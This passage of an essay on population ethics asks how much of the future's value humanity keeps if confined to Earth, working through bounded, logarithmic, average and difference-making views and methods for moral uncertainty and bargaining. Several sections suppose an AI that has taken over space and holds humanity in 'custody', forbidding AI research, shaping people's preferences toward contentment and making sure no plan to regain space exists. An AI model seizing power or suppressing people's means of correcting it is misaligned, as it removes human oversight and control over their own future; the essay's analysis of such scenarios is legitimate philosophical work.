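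The dilemma is also weaker when the prize has a physical limit. Starting from one solar system, a civilisation can grow tenfold only 22 times before it fills 10^22 star systems. Someone who made all 22 of the devil's trades would still have a 98 percent chance of winning. Her chance would fall to one in 10^22 only if she accepted much worse trades, each giving up nine-tenths of the probability for ten times the prize, and a theory can rule out those trades without being timid.

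Suppose, for example, that value grows with the square root of the number of utopias. A 10 percent chance of 20 utopias is worth 0.45 of one utopia, so the certain utopia is better. The one-in-10^22 gamble is worth only 10^-11 of a utopia, yet each of the devil's 22 trades is still worth making. Beckstead and Thomas therefore show that views other than linear ones also have strange implications, but their result isn't evidence that value is linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views like this one because they think these have almost all the problems of bounded views and would still favour extreme gambles if the prizes were large enough.

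Even if value grew only with the square root of the number of utopias, custody would still keep little of it, since one utopia would have 10^-11 of the value of 10^22. For one utopia to have half the value of 10^22 under a power law like this, multiplying the number of utopias by ten would have to raise the total value by only about 3 percent.

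## What is kept if value levels off?

One solar system can be worth half as much as the whole reachable universe only if value rises very slowly as resources grow. This happens on a bounded view, where total value approaches a limit it can't exceed. Value could also rise for ever but more and more slowly, as a logarithm does. Either way, the ten-billionth star adds much less than the first, so people who kept only Earth could keep a far larger share of the value than of the resources. How much larger depends on how soon value starts to level off and on whether lives elsewhere in the universe count towards the limit.

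### Why value might level off

People usually accept a limit on value because they are uncomfortable with gambles. Someone who won't risk a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a small chance of a vastly larger one probably thinks the extra size adds little. MacAskill argued in 2025 that anyone who accepts a limit for this reason should set it very low by cosmic standards. He thinks a utopia within the solar system would already put humanity more than halfway from extinction to the limit. The highest estimates of the share kept depend on this judgement.

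MacAskill doesn't endorse the view behind it. He thinks theories on which value diminishes are also seriously flawed, and said he had no positive theory that excited him. One commenter found it weird that morality would treat having 10^12 people as wonderful but adding any more as pointless. Another thought a utopia around one star would do very well by the standards of people alive now, because few of them have goals that need a galaxy. That argument gives a reason the limit might be low, but it depends on giving special weight to people who already exist.

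Expected utility theory supplies a more formal argument. Suppose somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is worth 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every prize is finite. MacAskill notes that if we extend the theory's axioms to gambles with infinitely many outcomes in the most natural way, they require an upper limit on value. A logarithm doesn't satisfy them, because the prizes can grow fast enough to cancel its flattening. But the axioms don't tell us where the limit is. If it lies far above anything that 10^22 stars could produce, value is practically linear over the whole range that humanity could affect, and Earth gains nothing from it.

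Value might also level off because variety runs out, an argument that doesn't start from gambles. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers life after technology has solved every practical problem. According to *Book review deep utopia*, he asks whether long lives and astronomical populations would exhaust the opportunities to be interesting. He suspects that once people have had every possible idea, further years of life would bring diminishing returns quite quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that he is unsure how serious this is, since people who ran out of art could learn to appreciate ever finer differences. He also suggests that we may value interesting things because curiosity helped our ancestors learn. If so, the limit might come from human tastes, which the designers of digital minds could change.

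Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that MacAskill wrote from joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, presents a formal theory of the value of variety. It compares a world of very good and very different lives with an equally large world in which everyone is an exact copy of the first world's best-off person. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, though almost all existing theories favor the copies, who have higher total and average wellbeing and are perfectly equal. On his theory, each experience lights up a small region in a space of possible experiences, and similar experiences add less and less light. In a toy version with nine regions, a region that receives x units of wellbeing has brightness x/(x + 1). Endless copies of one life can score at most 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

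Under this theory, Earth could achieve nearly all of the possible value or almost none of it, depending on how quickly a region fills up. The draft suggests that a near-perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Suppose there are 10^24 kinds of life, and a single life achieves half the value its kind can add. The 10^17 biological lives Earth could hold over a billion years would then achieve about one part in 20 million of the maximum. The 4 × 10^29 digital lives Earth could support at the Landauer limit would achieve nearly all of it, if people made them varied enough.

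But MacAskill also considers a case in which reaching the halfway point for one kind takes more than 10^36 copies. Even Bostrom's 10^58 digital lives across the cosmos would then fill each region to only about 1 percent. Up to that total, value would rise almost in proportion to the number of lives, so Earth's share would again be tiny.

In *The saturation view some responses*, MacAskill adds that a future full of joyful and diverse human-like lives might still cover only a small part of the space, because it would have no alien or AI-like lives. A human reservation would probably have this problem. Some of his readers thought the world of copies was better. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that swapping copies for varied lives makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answers that this objection would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond their benefits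 to people, and that most of us wouldn't choose to relive our best moment forever. A commenter replied that they would choose the better moment every time if they couldn't remember the earlier ones.

### Where the halfway point lies

A limit on value helps Earth only if a planet's resources are enough to get near it. Let R be the power that a civilisation uses, and suppose the value it achieves is

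V = R / (R + K)

This approaches 1 as R grows, and K is the power at which it reaches one half. If K is the Sun's output, 4 × 10^26 watts, a civilisation that uses all the Sun's light gets 50 percent of the possible value, just below MacAskill's "more than halfway". A civilisation with 10^22 Suns gets almost 100 percent. Earth's sunlight, 1.8 × 10^17 watts, gives only 4.5 × 10^-10 of the possible value. That is 10^22 times more than on a linear view, but still almost nothing, because the curve is nearly a straight line far below K.

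The table shows how the result changes with K. The first row takes its population, a hundred billion people, from common-sense utopia and assumes that each person uses about 2,500 watts, roughly today's world average.

| Halfway point, K | Value kept with Earth's sunlight | Value kept with the whole Sun |
|---|---|---|
| A hundred billion people, 2.5 × 10^14 W | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| Earth's sunlight, 1.8 × 10^17 W | 50% | almost 100% |
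| The Sun, 4 × 10^26 W | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 50% |
| The Milky Way, 4 × 10^37 W | 4.5 × 10^-21 | 10^-11 |

MacAskill's judgement is compatible with both the first row and the third. He considers a utopia *within* the solar system, which needn't use all of the Sun's light. A hundred billion people, each using as much energy as we do, would need about a seven-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Earth therefore has ample energy if their happiness and freedom bring humanity halfway to the limit, but it has almost none of what matters if the utopia's value comes from using a whole star. The intuition is about people's lives, so the reading based on happiness and freedom seems closer to it, and energy would then hardly limit the share kept.

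A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked why value should have a ceiling at all, when a logarithm also has diminishing returns. The reader pointed out that without a ceiling, enough barely happy lives could still outweigh a utopia, although it would take vastly more of them. In a finite universe, there may not be room for that many. Suppose value is

V = ln(1 + R/R0)

where R0 is today's energy use, about 2 × 10^13 watts. Earth's sunlight is 9,000 times R0 and 10^22 Suns are 2 × 10^35 times R0, so the share kept is

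ln(9,001) / ln(2 × 10^35) ≈ 9.1 / 81.3 ≈ 11%

Humanity would keep 38 percent of the future's value with the whole Sun and 69 percent with the Milky Way. Once a civilisation uses far more energy than we do today, each tenfold increase in its resources adds the same 2.8 percent of the total, whether it grows from one star to ten or from a billion galaxies to ten billion.

Earth keeps 11 percent of the value if value has no upper limit, and less than a billionth if value has a limit far beyond what Earth can reach. The logarithmic result is equally sensitive to R0, the power at which value starts to level off. Earth's share falls to 1 percent if R0 is the sunlight Earth receives, and to about 9 × 10^-12 if R0 is the Sun's total output. For the whole Sun to be worth half of everything, R0 would have to be about 40 kilowatts, roughly the power 400 human bodies use. Returns would then diminish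 sharply even at the scale of a village, which few people who want them to diminish at the scale of galaxies would accept.

### When much exists elsewhere

These calculations assume that nothing of value exists outside humanity's own future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the most natural bounded view limits the value of the whole universe, and the universe is much larger than the part humans can reach. If other civilisations flourish elsewhere, total value is already far along the curve. Everything humanity could ever do may then cover only a short stretch of it, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is almost straight.

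We can check this with the bounded function. Suppose civilisations elsewhere use resources B, and use them as well as humans would. If humans keep r out of a possible R, their share of the value they could have added is

share kept = (r / R) × (B + R + K) / (B + r + K)

If K and r are each one Sun and R is 10^22 Suns, humanity keeps half the value when there is nothing elsewhere. The share falls to a third if one other solar system holds a similar utopia, and to about one in a million if a million of them do. If the rest of the universe holds 99 times as much value as the best human future, the share is 1.01 × 10^-22, about 1 percent above the linear answer. As B, the value elsewhere, grows without limit, the share approaches r / R.

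The mathematics is sound, so the argument depends on how much value exists elsewhere in the universe. In its support, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the universe is at least about 150 times as large as the part we can reach, so if life arises independently in many places, at least 99 percent of it should be out of reach. But they also call alien civilisations entirely speculative. Size alone isn't enough, because galaxies that are barren, or full of lives that are neither good nor bad, would leave total value near the start of the curve. Someone who thinks humanity is probably alone can accept a limit on the value of the whole universe and still believe that a small reservation keeps most of the value.

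MacAskill's theory of variety offers another defence. If aliens live very differently from us, their experiences light up other regions, so the value of human lives doesn't depend on how many aliens there are. This defence is weaker if the universe is so large that some aliens resemble us. Forethought acknowledges that an infinite universe may already have lit up every region completely, in which case humans could add at most an infinitesimal amount of value.

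### Average utilitarianism

Average utilitarians judge a world by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. At first this seems to make the size of the future almost irrelevant. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people who each have a wellbeing of 1. Raising everyone to 2 brings the average to 2, while adding any number of people at 1.5 can never bring it above 1.5.

But the average has to include everyone, and that means people and animals who exist whatever we do. If there are Z of them, with average wellbeing c, then adding n people with wellbeing w changes the average by

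n(w − c) / (n + Z)

This has the same shape as R/(R + K), with the number of other beings as the halfway point. While n is much smaller than Z, doubling the number of people roughly doubles the difference they make. If a huge number of other beings have an average wellbeing of 0, adding people at 1.5 becomes better than raising the ten billion to 2 once about 7 billion are added. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as Z grows, average utilitarianism agrees more and more closely with a critical-level view whose critical level is c. They prove the same for variable-value views, which combine total and average wellbeing.

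Earth's share therefore depends on who else we count. The table assumes 10^17 human lives on Earth over the next billion years and 10^52 lives in the best feasible future, with people equally well off in both. Tarsney and Thomas take the 10^52 estimate from Bostrom.

| Who else counts | How many | Share kept with Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Past humans | 10^11 | 99.9999% |
| Mammals of the past 66 million years | 6.6 × 10^17 | 13% |
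| Vertebrates of the past 500 million years | 5 × 10^20 | 0.02% |
| Aliens, 99 for every life in the best human future | 10^54 | 10^-35 |

Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of mammals conservatively, assuming that at least 10^11 were alive at any time and that a tenth died each year. But a mouse arguably shouldn't count as much as a person. If each mammal counts as a fiftieth of a person, the total falls to the equivalent of about 10^16 people and Earth's share rises to about 90 percent. If mammals count in proportion to their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the total is about 10^13 and the share is 99.99 percent. An average utilitarian who believes we are alone in the universe would therefore have to decide how much past mammals count before saying whether humanity keeps most of the value or very little.

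Earth's share also depends on wellbeing, not just population. Tarsney and Thomas think the average wellbeing of wild animals is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative, so happy people on Earth would raise the overall average. They have no idea how well off aliens might be. If aliens greatly outnumber us and live better than people on Earth would, every human life lowers the average, and custody is worse than extinction. If people in the best feasible future would be ten times as far above the average as people on Earth, Earth's share is a tenth of the figure in the table. Their advantage could be much larger than tenfold if one mind can turn any amount of resources into wellbeing.

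### Counting only what humanity adds

Keeping a low limit in a crowded universe requires leaving the rest of the universe out of the calculation. One way is to count only beings in our causal future, meaning those our choices could still affect. This excludes past animals and unreachable aliens.

Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the world as a whole better, and they show that it can put people with identical values in conflict. Suppose A creates either one person with wellbeing 0, who will be dead before B chooses, or one with wellbeing −1, who will still be alive. B then creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. Both want the highest average among people in their own causal future. If A creates the person at 0, B can ignore that person and creates the one at 6, which makes A's average 3. If A creates the person at −1, B has to count that person and does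 better with the three at 5, which makes A's average 3.5. So A creates the person with a bad life, although both A and B would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.

A difference-making view instead applies the limit to what humanity adds to the universe, whatever exists elsewhere. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the desire to make a difference* how such a view can favor the option that is worse for the world. Suppose that if you do nothing, a coin flip decides whether the world's value is 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or slightly above 20. B is better for the world because it has the same chance of 10 and its other outcome is above 20. But someone with diminishing returns on her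 own contribution prefers adding a certain 10 to an even chance of adding nothing or slightly more than 20. If she values the square root of her contribution, she will choose B only if it adds more than 40 on tails.

When several people have such preferences, their choices can also combine to produce a worse outcome. Greaves and colleagues describe two donors who can each either save two lives for certain, while causing slight harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both donors gamble, they are sure to save four lives without doing any harm. If both dislike risk to their own contribution, they choose the safe option, which also saves four lives in total but causes the harm twice.

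The second problem arises only with more than one actor, so a defender could say that humanity as a whole doesn't face it, at least until we have to cooperate with another civilisation. The problem in the coin example arises even with one actor. Greaves and colleagues claim only that these preferences can't come from pure benevolence, not that they are always wrong. Someone who maximises the expected difference she makes avoids both problems, but her view is then linear, so she can't use it to defend a small reservation. The objection is serious if we are asking how good an outcome is, rather than whether humanity can be proud of its part in it.

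### How much a little suffering matters

Moorhouse and MacAskill have a further reason for thinking that few bounded views are easily satisfied. Real futures contain bad things as well as good ones, and it matters how we combine them. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their argument, gives formulas for two methods. If g is the amount of good, b the amount of bad and f a bounded function that treats them symmetrically, the value is

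f(g) − f(b) if we count them separately, or

f(g − b) if we count them jointly.

For example, let f(x) = x/(x + 1), and compare a future that has 10 units of good and 1 of bad with one that has 5 units of good and no bad. If we count good and bad separately, as f(good) − f(bad), the first future scores 0.41 and the second scores 0.83, so the second ranks higher. If we count them jointly, as f(good − bad), the scores are 0.90 and 0.83, so the first ranks higher.

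Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count good and bad separately, but then tiny amounts of bad can greatly reduce the future's value. Suppose one good solar system is enough to get halfway to the upper limit of 1, and a civilisation fills 10^22 star systems. If it puts one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad uses, that amounts to one solar system of suffering. The good is worth almost 1 and the bad takes away a half, so the future achieves only about half of the possible value. If the worst futures are worse than the best ones are good, as they think plausible, even less suffering would halve the value.

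They conclude that nearly all futures would fall far short of the best on such a view, but a small reservation might not. If one part in a million of what people do is bad, a civilisation around a single star still scores 0.499999, while one spread over 10^22 stars scores almost zero, because its 10^16 solar systems' worth of suffering almost cancels the good. On this function, if a fraction ε of everything is bad, the ideal size is 1/√ε solar systems, or a thousand when ε is one in a million. Counting good and bad separately therefore makes the best feasible future harder to reach but may raise the share that a small and very well-run society keeps. The sum would have to leave out any suffering that a misaligned AI might cause elsewhere, which could easily outweigh everything good on Earth.

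The society would also have to be very well run by our standards. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 10^13 wild vertebrates are alive today, most of them fish. Suppose good and bad each reach half their maximum value at the equivalent of a hundred billion human lives. If the average fish's life is bad and counts for a hundredth as much as a good human life, then in a society that kept Earth as a nature reserve, the wild animals alone would cancel out the value of a hundred billion people.

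Joint counting avoids this sensitivity but has a different problem. A future could contain a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of suffering that exactly balance, plus one common-sense utopia around a single star. Its net good is one utopia, so it scores more than half as much as the best possible future. Without the utopia, it would be no better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much.

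A defender of joint counting can answer that the utopia makes exactly as much difference here as it would in an otherwise empty universe. The result follows if the galaxies cancel out and one utopia is worth more than half of everything. But joint counting assumes that a million galaxies of suffering can be canceled out, and people who find the result absurd probably don't believe that.

Both methods also require deciding whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. Without a lower limit, a small chance of an astronomically bad future can outweigh a much larger chance of a near-perfect one, so the view may favour human extinction. With a lower limit, a world that already contains enormous suffering can hardly get worse, so it may be acceptable to add a trillion miserable lives for the sake of one that is barely worth living. Forethought calls this the problem of cheap suffering and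 considers it the strongest argument against MacAskill's own theory. Linear views avoid this problem but accept the extreme gambles that a limit is meant to prevent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that only a narrow set of views about value is easily satisfied. Such a view must set a low limit on value, apply that limit to humanity's own contribution, and count good and bad together. If humanity keeps only Earth, the third condition can be relaxed as long as the people there cause very little suffering. The first two are still necessary unless the rest of the universe contains little of value. A view that meets the second condition is a difference-making view, and so has the flaw that Greaves and colleagues describe.

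### What Earth under custody would lack

Even on a view that meets these conditions, the 0.8 in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example is the score for common-sense utopia, where people can live beyond Earth if they choose and science keeps advancing. An AI that feared a rival would have to stop people from leaving Earth, and it might forbid research into powerful AI.

If the value of a future is the product of its qualities, a reservation with a third of the utopia's autonomy, but equal to it in every other respect, would score about 0.27. People born there might not feel that anything was missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could shape their own preferences, and their children's, until they were content with far worse circumstances than they could have had. An AI that wanted a quiet reservation would have a reason to encourage this.

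The reservation might also be smaller and shorter-lived than the utopia. If value reaches half its limit at a hundred billion people, a steady population of ten billion achieves 9 percent of the limit. Earth has enough energy for ten times that many, but the AI may not leave people all of it, and people may prefer keeping forests to building more cities. If people can't leave Earth as the Sun brightens, their society may last only a fifth as long as one that can move around the solar system.

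Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on a bounded view, a civilisation with enough resources can approach the limit even if it uses them inefficiently. People with only one planet can't make up for inefficiency this way. On the logarithmic view, they keep 11 percent of the value if they use Earth's sunlight as well as the best feasible future would use the same amount. If they use it a thousandth as well, they keep about 3 percent, and if a millionth as well, about 0.01 percent.

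## What if we do not know which view is right?

Custody loses almost all of the future's value if value grows in proportion to resources, and perhaps very little if value has a low limit. We can't settle which is true with astronomy, because the question is a moral one. Philosophers call doubt about basic moral questions moral uncertainty, and they disagree about how someone who has it should choose.

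The simplest rule is to follow whichever view seems most likely. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the result then depends on how finely we divide the views. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that value has a low limit, and a 20 percent chance that each of three linear views is right, where the three differ only about what wellbeing is. Under this rule she would conclude that custody keeps most of the value, even though she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it keeps almost none.

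A more popular rule treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. We work out how good each option is on each view, weight the results by how likely we think each view is to be right, and choose the option with the highest average. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule at book length in *Moral Uncertainty*. *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) applies it to theories about what population size is best. Averaging requires a common unit of value, however, and moral views don't provide one.

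### An average of 0.53

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the rule with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. One is linear. The other two put the same upper limit on value, but only one of them also limits how bad things can get.

| Outcome | Linear view | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
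| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.53

so a guaranteed utopia is about as good as a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise.

Nearly all of the 0.53 comes from the two bounded views. Replacing 0.0001 with 10^-22, which is closer to the physical ratio between one solar system and the reachable stars, leaves the average at 0.53. With this method, the size of the universe hardly matters, and the share kept is roughly 0.8 times the credence in a low limit. Someone with 10 percent credence would get about 0.08.

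The equal credences are only for illustration, and they favor custody too much. Tarsney and Thomas show that average utilitarianism and similar theories behave like linear ones in a universe with a very large population. Someone who rejects total utilitarianism may therefore still have most of her credence in views on which Earth is worth almost nothing compared with space.

A bigger problem is that the calculation treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally large on every view, though nothing in the views themselves requires that. Greaves and Ord give an example with two populations, one of 4 people with a wellbeing of 50 each and one of 16 people with 25 each. The small population is better by 25 on the average view, and the large one is better by 200 on the total view. If we give both views equal credence, the large population seems better. But if we multiply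 every value on the average view by a million, which changes only the units, the small population comes out better.

We can still use 0.53 as the fraction of the value we should expect custody to keep, because it is the average of three possible answers, and averaging fractions requires no common unit. But we can't use it to decide which gambles to prefer to custody, because losing 1 percent of the value might be far worse on one view than on another.

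### Weighting each view by its stakes

To compare gambles, we need to say how large the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is on each view. Call this gap the view's stakes, S. If c is our credence in a view and s is the share custody keeps on it, then

share kept = Σ(c × S × s) / Σ(c × S)

The numerator is the expected value of custody and the denominator is the expected value of the best feasible future, with extinction counted as zero in both. The formula assumes that one future could be best on every view. This is roughly true for linear views and views with a low limit on value, since a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies would have plenty of room for one ideal solar system.

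Suppose we have 99 percent credence in a low limit on which custody keeps 0.8 of the value, and 1 percent in a linear view on which it keeps practically nothing. If the stakes are a million times larger on the linear view, the share kept is

(0.99 × 0.8) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 10^6) ≈ 8 × 10^-5

A 1 percent doubt has lowered the share ten-thousandfold. The table gives the result for other credences and stakes.

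| Credence in the linear view | Equal stakes | 100 times the stakes | A million times | 10^22 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.40 | 8 × 10^-5 | 8 × 10^-21 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.07 | 7 × 10^-6 | 7 × 10^-22 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.008 | 8 × 10^-7 | 8 × 10^-23 |

When the stakes differ by a factor of a million or more, it hardly matters whether we think the linear view is unlikely or has about a 50% chance of being right.

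Ratios this large arise naturally if we start from small things instead of from the best feasible future. People who disagree about galaxies may still agree on how good it is for one planet to flourish rather than die. Suppose, then, that custody is better than extinction by the same amount on every view. A view on which custody keeps a share s must have stakes 1/s times that amount, and the formula becomes

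share kept = 1 / Σ(c / s)

With Moorhouse and MacAskill's credences and scores, this gives 0.0003 instead of 0.53. (The two formulas are the harmonic and the arithmetic mean of the same numbers.)

Earth receives 4.5 × 10^-30 of the total sunlight. If we give the linear view 1 percent credence, humanity's share of the value is 4.5 × 10^-28. On this scale, being 99 percent sure of a low limit raises the share only a hundredfold.

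### When the total view prevails

Greaves and Ord say that one theory "overpowers" another when it settles the choice even though we have low credence in it, because much more is at stake according to that theory. They compare the total view with the average view, two views on which each extra person adds less value than the last, and two person-affecting views, which count only people who would exist anyway.

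One of their cases is close to ours. Humanity can stay on Earth, or the present generation can accept a somewhat worse life so that others can settle more planets. On the total view, the advantage of settling grows without limit as the number of planets grows. On the other theories, settling may be worse than staying, but never by more than a fixed amount. With enough planets, any credence above zero in the total view therefore makes settlement the better choice.

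Greaves and Ord also check whether realistic numbers are large enough. They imagine settling 100,000 planets in our galaxy for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. Measured in centuries of present-day life on Earth, each planet adds 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 100, so together they add ten million. The sacrifice is a tenth of one century's wellbeing. The total view therefore prevails over a person-affecting view if our credence in it exceeds about one in 100 million. In a second case, where people give up 0.1 percent of their wellbeing to make extinction slightly less likely, the threshold is about 1 percent.

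Custody is a harsher test for person-affecting views. Suppose everyone now alive does as well on Earth as they would in the best feasible future, so that on a person-affecting view custody loses nothing at all. The total view counts 10^17 lives on Earth and 10^52 in the best feasible future, as before. If a good life for someone who already exists is worth the same on both views, and we have 99 percent credence in the person-affecting one, the share kept is

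(0.01 × 10^17 + 0.99 × 8 × 10^9) / (0.01 × 10^52) ≈ 10^-35

This is the same as on the total view alone. The eight billion people now alive are too few to affect it.

Strictly, a blend of the total view and critical-level views prevails. A 40 percent credence in the total view and a 10 percent credence in a critical-level view with a given wellbeing threshold have the same effect as a 50 percent credence in one with a fifth of that threshold. The blend differs little from the total view if people in the best feasible future have excellent lives. If their lives were mediocre and the threshold were high, filling the galaxies could be worse than leaving them empty.

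All these thresholds depend on the assumption that helping an existing person is worth the same on each view. Greaves and Ord say that "all bets are off" if we instead choose a scale designed to give every theory equal influence.

Greaves and Ord also ask whether overpowering discredits the rule that produces it. A tiny credence that burning cats is extremely good shouldn't lead us to burn them. They think the total view is different, because it is a serious contender that deserves perhaps 1 percent credence even from people who dislike it. Acting on it is more like insuring a house against an unlikely fire. But they accept that some readers will reasonably reject the rule.

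The comparison with insurance is fair at a credence of 1 percent, but the formula also applies to much smaller credences. If the stakes differ by a factor of 10^22, the linear view still dominates at a credence of one in a billion billion, and that case is much more like burning the cats.

### Choosing a common scale

Choosing a common scale is called normalisation, and Moorhouse and MacAskill compare several methods. One is to pick two outcomes, such as extinction and the best feasible future, or the worst and best outcomes, and treat the difference in value between them as the same on every view. Another, variance normalisation, starts from a probability distribution over outcomes and makes one standard deviation of value worth the same on every view, so that no view has higher stakes in general than another.

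They also build a scale by comparing two views at a time. The linear view and the view with only an upper limit treat bad things the same way, so they give the worst future the same disvalue on both. The two bounded views treat good things the same way, so they give the gap between extinction and the upper limit the same value on both. Linking the two comparisons gives the linear view 10,000 times the stakes of either bounded view.

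The next table applies each method to Moorhouse and MacAskill's scores for common-sense utopia, giving each view equal credence. The variance method requires a probability distribution over futures, so its row assumes a 20 percent chance of extinction, a one-in-10,000 chance of the best feasible future, and common-sense utopia otherwise.

| What we hold equal across the views | Stakes on the linear view, limits on both, limit on good only | Share kept |
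|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 1, 1, 1 | 0.53 |
| Worst to best | 1, 1, 0.0002 | 0.40 |
| Worst to extinction | 1, 1, 0.0001 | 0.40 |
| One standard deviation | 32, 1, 1 | 0.05 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10,000, 1, 1 | 0.0003 |

If the linear score were 10^-22 instead of 0.0001, with correspondingly larger stakes, the pairwise method would give about 3 × 10^-22. Someone with the same credences can therefore conclude that humanity would keep more than half of the value or almost none of it, depending on which method she uses.

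The methods also rank risky plans differently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 percent chance of eutopia (a near-best future) and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 percent chance of eutopia, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. If the gap in value between extinction and the best future is held equal across views, the cautious plan comes out far ahead and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction, because dystopia is so bad on the view that sets no limit on how bad a future can be. Variance normalisation slightly favours the cautious plan, and the pairwise method strongly favours the ambitious one.

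Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three methods that compare extreme outcomes, because those methods make a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose someone at the time was choosing between actions with effects of a known size, such as improving life in one city. If she set the gap in value between extinction and the best future equal across views, then after the discovery she would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its earlier weight in that choice. It seems absurd that a moral view should lose influence because there is more for it to apply to.

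This is a good reason to distrust the 0.53 as a guide to gambles. But the pairwise method also has an awkward implication: the same discovery would have multiplied the linear view's stakes in the whole future by a billion. People who already think that linear views have too much influence over questions about space will find that no easier to accept.

Variance normalisation avoids the objection only if we fix the distribution before learning how large our universe is. That distribution has to include universes far larger than ours, which can reverse the result. Suppose we add to the distribution behind the table a one-in-ten-billion chance of a future a million times better than the best one feasible here. The linear view's standard deviation rises a thousandfold, so after normalisation its stakes in our universe fall to a thousandth of what they were. The share of value kept rises from 5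 percent to 79 percent. A possibility this remote shouldn't make so much difference, and we have no obvious principle for deciding whether to include it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that the more plausible methods give linear views larger stakes when all the options are better than extinction. In a footnote to the Forethought edition of their essay, they concede that reasoning from ignorance about the universe could leave unbounded views with very little influence in this case.

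### A parliament of moral theories

An alternative to averaging is to imagine delegates for each moral theory negotiating. Bostrom (2009) proposed a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, though he called it "a kind of metaphor" and not a finished method. The LessWrong post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* discusses someone with 10 percent credence in utilitarianism and 90 percent in egoism. The egoist delegates get their way on most questions, but the utilitarian delegates win concessions on the few that matter most to them.

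Newberry and Ord suggest a voting rule in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Delegates can trade votes and propose compromises beforehand. Because even a small group has some chance of winning, the majority has a reason to negotiate with it.

Suppose the parliament has to choose between guaranteed custody and a gamble with even odds of the best feasible future or extinction. With 99 low-limit delegates and one linear delegate, custody has a 99 percent chance of winning. That chance would be the same if the linear delegate's stakes were a million times larger, because delegates get no extra votes for having more at stake. It would also be the same if the gamble had a 1 percent or 70 percent chance of success. The parliament therefore has no single probability at which custody and the gamble are equally good, so it gives no single figure for the share of value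 kept.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, replace the voting with formal bargaining theory. A standard solution, due to the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together each party's gain over what it would get if talks failed, and picks the agreement with the largest product. Here our credences serve as exponents. If the delegates agree to take the gamble with probability x, and failure to agree means extinction, the product is

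(0.8 − 0.3x)^0.99 × (0.5x)^0.01

The product is largest when x is about 0.027, so the linear delegate gets a 2.7 percent chance of the gamble. Multiplying the linear delegate's stakes by a million multiplies every possible product by the same factor, so the best x stays the same. Bargaining therefore keeps one view from overpowering the other through larger stakes, and it doesn't require a common unit.

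The outcome depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. If failure means custody instead of extinction, any chance of the gamble makes the low-limit delegates worse off, so they refuse and x is zero.

### Bargaining when one side has Earth

If humans controlled space expansion, almost all the delegates for the two kinds of view could be satisfied at once. The low-limit delegates could have one solar system run as a common-sense utopia, which would give them at least 0.8 of the value they hoped for. The linear delegates could decide how to use the other 10^22 stars and would lose only about one part in 10^22 of the value they hoped for.

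Under custody, the AI takes what would have gone to the linear delegates, while the low-limit delegates may keep nearly everything they wanted. The low-limit delegates could not compensate them, because even the whole Earth would give the linear delegates only about 10^-30 of what they had lost.

The linear and low-limit delegates could still trade over small chances of getting space back. Suppose a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of recovering the best feasible future and an equal chance of destroying Earth. On the linear view, the plan is worth about 10^23 times as much as custody with Earth's sunlight. On the low limit, it gains 0.2 if it succeeds and loses 0.8 if it fails, for an expected loss of 0.6 millionths. In return for support, the linear delegates could offer their votes on how people run Earth, which are almost worthless to them. The low-limit delegates should accept if those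 votes would improve life there by even one part in a million.

A deal like this requires a plan that might work, and the AI would try to make sure there was none. Without such a plan, the linear delegates have nothing to trade their votes for, so they might as well give them away.

### Would linear views have traded away our universe?

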